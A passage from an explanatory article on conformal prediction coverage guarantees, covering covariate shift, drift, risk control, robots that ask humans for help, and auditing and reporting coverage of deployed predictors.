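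Suppose patients over 80 made up 20% of the calibration population and will make up 50% of future admissions. Each patient over 80 gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each younger patient gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the two largest of the nine calibration errors, 2.7 and 3.6 days, belong to the only two patients over 80, the calibration weights add up to 9.375. A new younger patient raises the total to 10. The calibration cases account for 94% of that, which is enough for 90% coverage, so the threshold is 3.6 days, as before. A new patient over 80 raises the total to 11.875. The calibration cases account for only 79% of that, so the threshold is infinite because the calibration set has too few patients over 80.

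Weighting makes data-conditional coverage less predictable because a few heavily weighted cases can determine the threshold. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) found on four public data sets that coverage varied more between calibration draws with weighting than without a shift.

A PAC guarantee is still possible if the weights are known and bounded. One method, by Park and colleagues, keeps each calibration case with a probability proportional to its weight. The remaining cases follow the future distribution, so the ordinary binomial condition applies to them. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* considers a subgroup with a weight of 21 that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of future cases. From 1,000 calibration cases, Park's method would keep about 48 on average,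 which is too few for a PAC guarantee of 95% coverage with 95% confidence, since that needs at least 59.

The same paper keeps all the cases with their weights and runs the weighted method at a stricter working level. This adjustment depends mainly on the average weight among the 5% of future cases with the largest weights (5.2 here) and much less on the maximum weight (21). With 1,000 calibration cases, the paper's formula gives a working level of about 1% for the 5% target, so the threshold is conservative but finite.

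Users usually have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data. If the estimates are wrong by 0.1 on average, marginal coverage can fall by up to 5 percentage points. Errors in the weights also bias the PAC guarantee by an unknown amount, but only to the extent that they are related to the scores. If the user has limits that certainly contain each weight, a more conservative calculation keeps the PAC guarantee exact.

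Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) proved in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* that no method can give useful prediction sets with a finite-sample guarantee unless the user fully knows either how the distribution of inputs changes or how the answer depends on the input. Their method needs a good estimate of just one of the two, but its guarantee holds only in large samples.

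### Giving recent cases more weight

When the distribution drifts in an unknown way, a user can rely more on recent cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, fix the weights in advance, for example 0.99 for the latest case, 0.99² for the one before, and so on. For independent cases, marginal coverage falls short of 1−α by at most

Σ wᵢ × 2dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

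where wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i and dᵢ is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the new case. Old cases may have a large dᵢ, but their small weights limit the harm.

If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case, weights that shrink by 1% per case keep the coverage loss below 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of cases since the change. This bound is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. The user needs to know roughly how fast the distribution is changing, but not how. If the data are exchangeable, the fixed weights do not reduce coverage, but they widen the intervals because the threshold is based on fewer cases.

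Barber and colleagues tested ordinary and weighted full conformal prediction on data about electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, with a 90% coverage target. The ordinary method covered 85.2% of cases, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data into a random order, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which shows that the drift had caused the loss of coverage.

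They also predicted changes in county vote counts in the 2020 US presidential election, using counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the rest. Giving more weight to counties with similar populations raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%. Using the weights to fit the model as well raised it to 84.0%, which was still below 90%.

### Adjusting the level after each error

If true answers keep arriving, the user can correct the miss rate directly. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that raises the working level slightly after each covered case and lowers it more after each miss. If αₜ is the level for case t, and eₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the next level is

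αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − eₜ),

where η is a step size that the user chooses. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise:

1. Adding up the steps over m cases shows that the total change in the level equals η times (αm − number of misses).
2. At a level of 0 or below, the method outputs every possible answer and cannot miss, so the level then rises. At 1 or above, it outputs the empty set and always misses, so the level then falls. The level therefore always stays between −η and 1+η.
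3. The total change is thus limited, so for a starting level of α ≤ 1/2, the share of misses differs from α by at most (1−α+η)/(ηm).

With α = 0.1, η = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the share of misses lies between 8.1% and 11.9%, even if someone chose the cases to defeat the method.

This guarantee concerns only the average over the whole sequence. A method that repeatedly outputs every possible answer for nine cases and the empty set for the tenth also has 90% coverage in the long run, but it is useless. Online validity also concerns a sequence of changing predictors, but under exchangeability each prediction has the right error probability before its case arrives. Prinster and colleagues describe the guarantees of level-adjusting methods as most meaningful "in the long run" and those of weighted methods as holding at prediction time. Neither is a PAC guarantee for a frozen predictor.

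### When the model's choices change the data

A model can change the distribution of future data. In protein design, for example, an algorithm may use its earlier results to choose the next protein to test, so the new case depends on the labelled data. Prinster and colleagues proved that conformal prediction can give marginal coverage for any data with a joint density, by weighting every ordering of the cases by its probability. In general this requires knowing the density and computing a factorial number of terms. It becomes practical when only the algorithm's selection probabilities change, because the user knows them.

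People affected by a model may also react to it. If a bank lends to more applicants, the loans may change who defaults. Mahrous and Di Pietro study the case where developers retrain a predictor until it is stable, meaning that the population's reaction no longer changes it. They use a sensitivity constant L to bound how fast the data distribution changes, in total variation distance, as the predictor changes. If the calibrated predictor is within distance ε of the stable one, marginal coverage at the stable point is at least 1−α−Lε.

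They show that the data needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1−L)², so it takes four times as much data at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee informative sets for all such populations. In their lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. L depends on the distance measure chosen for the predictors, so the cut-off at 1 means little unless that measure is specified.

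*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a PAC-type guarantee for a threshold that affects the data. The user starts with the safest threshold, then repeatedly collects fresh data under the current threshold and relaxes it a little, allowing for sampling error and the population's reaction. With probability at least 1−δ, the error rate stays within the target at every step. The user must supply a limit on how strongly people react, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low.

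### Coverage for each kind of case

Even if the future distribution never changes, coverage can differ between groups of patients. Suppose a margin covers 95% of stays for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the marginal guarantee holds. A PAC guarantee can hold too, since it bounds the same average. More calibration data would not raise coverage for the remaining fifth.

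Uneven coverage also means that a change in the mix of patients can lower overall coverage. If that fifth grows to half of all admissions, overall coverage falls to 82.5%. If coverage were 90% at every input, no change in the mix could bring overall coverage below 90%.

Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, showed that exact input-conditional coverage without assumptions on the distribution forces uselessly large sets. The result applies when no single input has a positive probability, as with a continuous measurement such as blood pressure. The argument, in the form that Vovk gives in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, is by contradiction:

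1. Suppose a method has coverage of at least 1−α at every input, for every distribution, but its intervals have limited length in some region of inputs.
2. Choose a part of that region so small that the labelled data almost certainly contain no case from it. If it has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 labelled cases miss it with probability 99.9%.
3. Imagine a second population that is the same everywhere else, but whose answers inside this small part are spread evenly over an enormous range.
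4. The labelled data almost always look the same in both populations, so the method outputs the same limited intervals in both. In the second population, these miss nearly every answer in the small part, which contradicts the assumed coverage there.

For numerical answers, the expected length must therefore be infinite at almost every input. For classification, each label must be in the set with probability at least 1−α, so with ten labels and α = 0.1 the set contains at least nine of them on average. A method that ignores the data and outputs every answer with probability 1−α, and nothing otherwise, does just as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that the conclusion holds for every distribution without repeated inputs, including easy ones. The result matters because whole subgroups of patients may receive inaccurate predictions without input-conditional coverage, as *The limits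 of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains.

The hospital can still get a guarantee for each ward or age group by calibrating each one separately, but coverage can vary within a group. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) calls group-wise coverage a practical compromise. Its method guarantees only marginal coverage, but trains a second model on recent labelled cases to find inputs where an old model is likely to fail.

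To measure how uneven coverage is, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set will cover the case. If coverage were 90% at every input, no classifier could do better than always predicting 90%. Any improvement on new cases is evidence of uneven coverage, and its size gives a conservative estimate of the average deviation from 90%. In the example with 95% and 70%, the average deviation is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 percentage points. The classifier can pool information across inputs, whereas a direct comparison of groups needs many cases in each. Coverage may still be uneven if the classifier finds no pattern, because the classifier may be too weak or the test cases too few.

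## Which guarantee suits which use of a predictive model?

The choice between the marginal and the PAC guarantee depends on whose misses matter and whether those misses come from one calibration set or many. The table applies these criteria to six uses, each with 1,000 calibration cases, a 10% limit on misses and, for the PAC guarantee, 95% confidence.

| Use | Error rate that matters | Guarantee | Threshold, counted from the smallest score |
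|---|---|---|---|
| A family wants a price range for the one house it is selling | Chance that this one range misses | Marginal | 901st |
| A courier firm recalibrates its delivery-time model every night | Share of misses over a year | Marginal | 901st |
| A hospital freezes a model and uses it on thousands of patients | Long-run miss rate of that predictor | PAC | 916th |
| A supplier calibrates separately for 1,000 hospitals and pays for every miss | Share of misses across all hospitals | Marginal | 901st |
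| The same supplier promises a limit to one hospital | That hospital's long-run miss rate | PAC | 916th |
| The same supplier promises the limit to all 1,000 hospitals at once | The highest of the 1,000 miss rates | PAC, with δ divided by 1,000 | 936th |

The family uses its calibration set for only one prediction, so an unlucky threshold can't affect later ones. The marginal guarantee therefore describes its whole risk, and a PAC threshold would only widen the range. Full conformal prediction is also computationally feasible here, because there is only one new case.

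The courier firm makes many predictions but also uses many calibration sets. Suppose it adds 100 deliveries a day and calibrates on the latest 1,000, which the current model has not trained on. A threshold that is too high or too low by chance then lasts about ten days, until the calibration set has been replaced. If delivery times do not drift, the miss rate averaged over a year has a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for a single fixed threshold.

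For the supplier, the average over calibration sets describes the miss rate across all its hospitals. If each hospital admits 1,000 patients, the ordinary threshold gives a total miss rate of 9.99%, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 percentage points, so the supplier can budget accurately for compensation. But nearly half of the hospitals have a predictor with a long-run miss rate above 10%, so many customers get less coverage than they expected.

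### Limiting a cost other than a miss

Some tasks need a measure of how much a prediction misses, not just whether it misses. A program that marks a tumour on a scan rarely gets every pixel right, and a doctor cares about the share of the tumour left outside the marked area. This share, between 0 and 1, is the *loss*. The program estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the tumour and marks the pixel if that probability is at least 1−λ. Raising λ can only enlarge the marked area, so it never increases the loss. The *risk* of λ is its average loss over future scans.

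Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the marginal guarantee to losses of this kind. Their method chooses λ as follows:

1. For each λ, add up the losses on the n calibration scans.
2. Add 1, the largest possible loss, to stand for the new scan.
3. Divide by n+1, and take the smallest λ for which the result is at most α.

With 1,000 scans and α = 0.1, the average calibration loss may be at most 9.91%. The method works because, if the 1 in step 2 were replaced with the new scan's true loss, the chosen λ would depend on all n+1 scans in the same way. By exchangeability, the new scan's expected loss at that λ would equal the average of the n+1 losses, which is at most α. The λ that the method actually uses is at least as large, so the expected loss is no higher. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method is split conformal prediction.

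In a test on images of polyps, which are growths in the gut, the method used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the share of polyp tissue it missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the share was above 10% in about 45% of the splits. Some of this spread comes from the choice of test images, but the choice of calibration images alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.75 points.

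The spread also implies that the loss on a single image has a standard deviation of about 24 points. The standard deviation would be 0 if the program left out a tenth of every polyp, and 30 if it missed one whole polyp in ten and marked the others perfectly. The missed tissue is therefore concentrated in a minority of images. A developer who worries about those images can set the loss to 1 when the program leaves out more than half of a polyp and 0 otherwise, which turns the problem back into one of coverage.

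A clinic that calibrates once needs a limit on the risk of the one setting it will use. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) provides one for independent draws by applying the upper-confidence-bound procedure that Hulsman describes to the risk instead of the miss rate. The procedure chooses the smallest λ such that, at that λ and every larger one, an upper limit on the risk, valid with probability 1−δ, is at most α.

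The user can examine many settings without a correction because risk falls as λ grows. The method can choose a setting that is too lenient only if the upper limit is wrong at the point where the true risk crosses α, which happens with probability at most δ. With 1,000 scans and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires an average calibration loss of at most 6.1%. A normal approximation based on the polyp spread would allow about 8.8%.

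Both methods require the loss to fall as λ grows. That fails if, for example, the loss also counts healthy tissue inside the marked area. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss under their method can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose. *Learn then Test* (2021) offers a method that works without this requirement:

1. Fix a list of K candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
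2. For each setting, compute a p-value, the probability of calibration losses this low if the risk were exactly α.
3. Keep the settings with a p-value of at most δ/K.
4. Choose any of these, such as the one that marks the least healthy tissue.

With probability at least 1−δ, every setting that remains after step 3 has a risk of at most α, so the user can choose any of them in step 4 without losing the guarantee. A setting can also combine several parameters. If no setting passes, the user has to collect more data or accept a higher risk limit.

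The marginal guarantee can also hold without a falling loss. One method, reviewed in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), replaces the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any larger one. This is valid, but very conservative unless the loss already falls almost steadily as λ increases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof needs a falling loss only to make the choice of λ stable, so a method that is stable for another reason can have a similar guarantee.

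### Robots that ask for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, faced the problem of one calibration set serving many tasks. They used a language model, mainly Google's PaLM-2L, to choose a robot's next action. An instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there are two bowls on the counter, and dangerous if one of them is metal. Their system, KnowNo, worked as follows:

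1. The language model proposed four possible actions, and the system added "an option not listed here".
2. The language model then answered a multiple-choice question about which option was correct. Its probability for each letter served as its confidence in that option.
3. The prediction set contained every option whose probability was above a calibrated cut-off.
4. If the set had one option, the robot carried it out. If it had several, the robot asked a person to choose. The person stopped the robot if the right action was not among them.

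If the person always answers the robot's questions correctly, the robot chooses the wrong action only when the prediction set omits the right one, so coverage equals the share of correct plans. For tasks with several steps, the score depends on the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step, so one cut-off covers the whole task.

Like Balinsky and Balinsky, Ren and colleagues overstated the problem by writing that the marginal guarantee would require a fresh calibration set for each new task. To avoid this, they used Vovk's PAC result with 400 calibration scenarios and δ = 0.01. For a coverage target of 85%, the exact binomial condition lowers the working error level from 15% to 11%, so the threshold is the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. Using the 341st would have left about a 48% chance of coverage below 85%. Labelling the 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half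 for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

In an office kitchen with a target of 85%, a mobile robot had the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the robot carries it out successfully. Without help, the plan was right in 62% of trials. With another language model, GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters, the plan was still right in 87% of trials, but the system asked for help 86% of the time.

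Some later papers state only the marginal guarantee, not the PAC guarantee. One is *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), which trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets so that it asks for help less often. Another is *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which addresses the gap between planning and execution. Its system predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, and if it concludes that none would work, a person demonstrates the movement. The paper calibrates the system on 80 task sequences for a target coverage of 85%. By the Beta law, coverage then has a standard deviation of 3.9 points and a roughly 10% chance of being below 80%. The 40 test cases, with a standard error of 5.6 points, were too few to detect such a shortfall reliably.

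Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, returned to a guarantee for the fixed system. Their robot runs on a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and it hands control to an expert when the model's estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The loss is 1 if the task fails for any reason, including failures of execution. They tested each of ten candidate thresholds on 200 simulated calibration tasks and applied Learn then Test with δ = 0.05. Among the thresholds that passed, they chose the one with which the robot handed over control least often. Because the expert's corrections go into a memory that changes the robot's later behaviour, they recalibrated on fresh tasks after each update, dividing δ among the rounds.

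The system reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings. In the twelfth, it succeeded in 78.9% of 1,000 test runs against a target of 80%, a shortfall smaller than the standard error of 1.3 points. The gap between calibration and test results is larger. To pass at the 80% target, a threshold must succeed in at least 175 of the 200 calibration tasks (87.5%), but in the three settings with that target, the system succeeded in only 83.2%, 78.9% and 83.1% of test runs. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap. The test runs may have been harder than the calibration runs, in which case the guarantee would not apply to them.

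In tests, the robot asked for help more often when the calibration set was smaller, at 55.1% of decision points with 50 calibration tasks and 45.9% with 400. Its success rate stayed near 72%.

### Checking a predictor after deployment

A coverage guarantee depends on its assumptions, so a user should audit a predictor by drawing a random sample of past predictions and counting the outcomes that fell outside their prediction sets. With 90% coverage and 500 outcomes, the standard error of the estimated coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points.

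An audit can test whether the predictor's long-run miss rate is above 10%, whatever the calibration method. If the true rate were 10%, an audit of 500 predictions would find 62 or more misses less than 5% of the time, so 62 misses (12.4%) would be evidence that the rate is above 10%.

An audit can also test whether something has gone wrong since calibration, such as a change in the patients or a fault in the software. The test has to allow for random variation in both the calibration and audit samples. With 1,000 calibration cases and 500 audited outcomes, the audited coverage has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and the beta-binomial distribution for a batch gives the exact cut-offs.

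| Threshold, from 1,000 calibration scores | Expected misses among 500 | Misses that indicate a long-run rate above 10% | Misses that luck would produce less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901st (marginal) | 50 | 62 | 65 |
| 916th (PAC) | 42 | 62 | 56 |

If an audit of the marginal threshold finds 63 misses, the predictor probably misses too often, but the cause could be an unlucky calibration set, and a stricter threshold may be enough to fix it. If an audit of the PAC threshold finds 58 misses, the long-run miss rate may still be at or below 10%, but the new patients probably differ from the calibration patients. The hospital should find out how they differ before the difference grows.

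An audit of 500 reliably detects large increases in the miss rate but not small ones. It finds at least 62 misses about 96% of the time if the miss rate has risen to 15%, but only about 41% of the time if it has risen to 12%. Even if the audit finds exactly 50 misses, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 12.5%.

Repeated audits also make false alarms more likely. If the hospital audited 500 outcomes every month, a predictor with a miss rate of exactly 10% would reach 62 misses in at least one audit in about 44% of years, so each monthly test needs a stricter cut-off. If the predictor fails an audit, the audited outcomes can serve as a new calibration set, but the next audit then needs new outcomes.

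The supplier with 1,000 hospitals can also check how much the miss rate varies between them. Because each hospital calibrates on its own patients, the miss rate in every audit follows the same distribution, however much the hospitals differ. With 500 audited outcomes each, the miss rates should have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. A much wider spread means that something is wrong at some of the hospitals.

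Coverage can be adequate overall but poor in one group. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found conformal predictions unreliable for individual classes and patient attributes. If a ward supplies only 25 of the 500 outcomes, the standard error of its estimated coverage is 6 percentage points, so a hospital concerned about that ward should sample more of its patients.

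### What a report of coverage should state

The statement "90% coverage" can describe any of the guarantees above. A reader can tell them apart only if the report also gives:

- n, and where the calibration cases came from;
- α, or the loss and its limit if the guarantee is not about misses;
- δ, or a statement that the guarantee is only marginal;
- what the rate averages over, such as new cases only, calibration sets as well, or all patient groups together;
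- when the developer last recalibrated, and whether the model has changed since then.

Research papers should also report how much coverage varies between calibration draws. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) does this for a filter that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers. It gives the mean and standard deviation of its main experiment over 100 random splits. The standard deviation matters to someone who will calibrate only once, but it also includes noise from the finite test set. With 2,400 answers, of which 960 are for calibration and 720 for testing, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 points at a 90% target, while the calibration draw alone would contribute about 1 point. Readers can separate the two sources of variation only if the paper gives both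 sample sizes.

A hospital's report might read: "The margin is the 916th smallest error among 1,000 randomly chosen patients discharged between January and June 2026. With 95% confidence over the choice of those patients, it covers at least 90% of future stays, averaged over all wards, if the patient population does not change. We last recalibrated on 1 July 2026 and have not changed the model since. In a random audit of 500 stays in October, 44 fell outside the margin."
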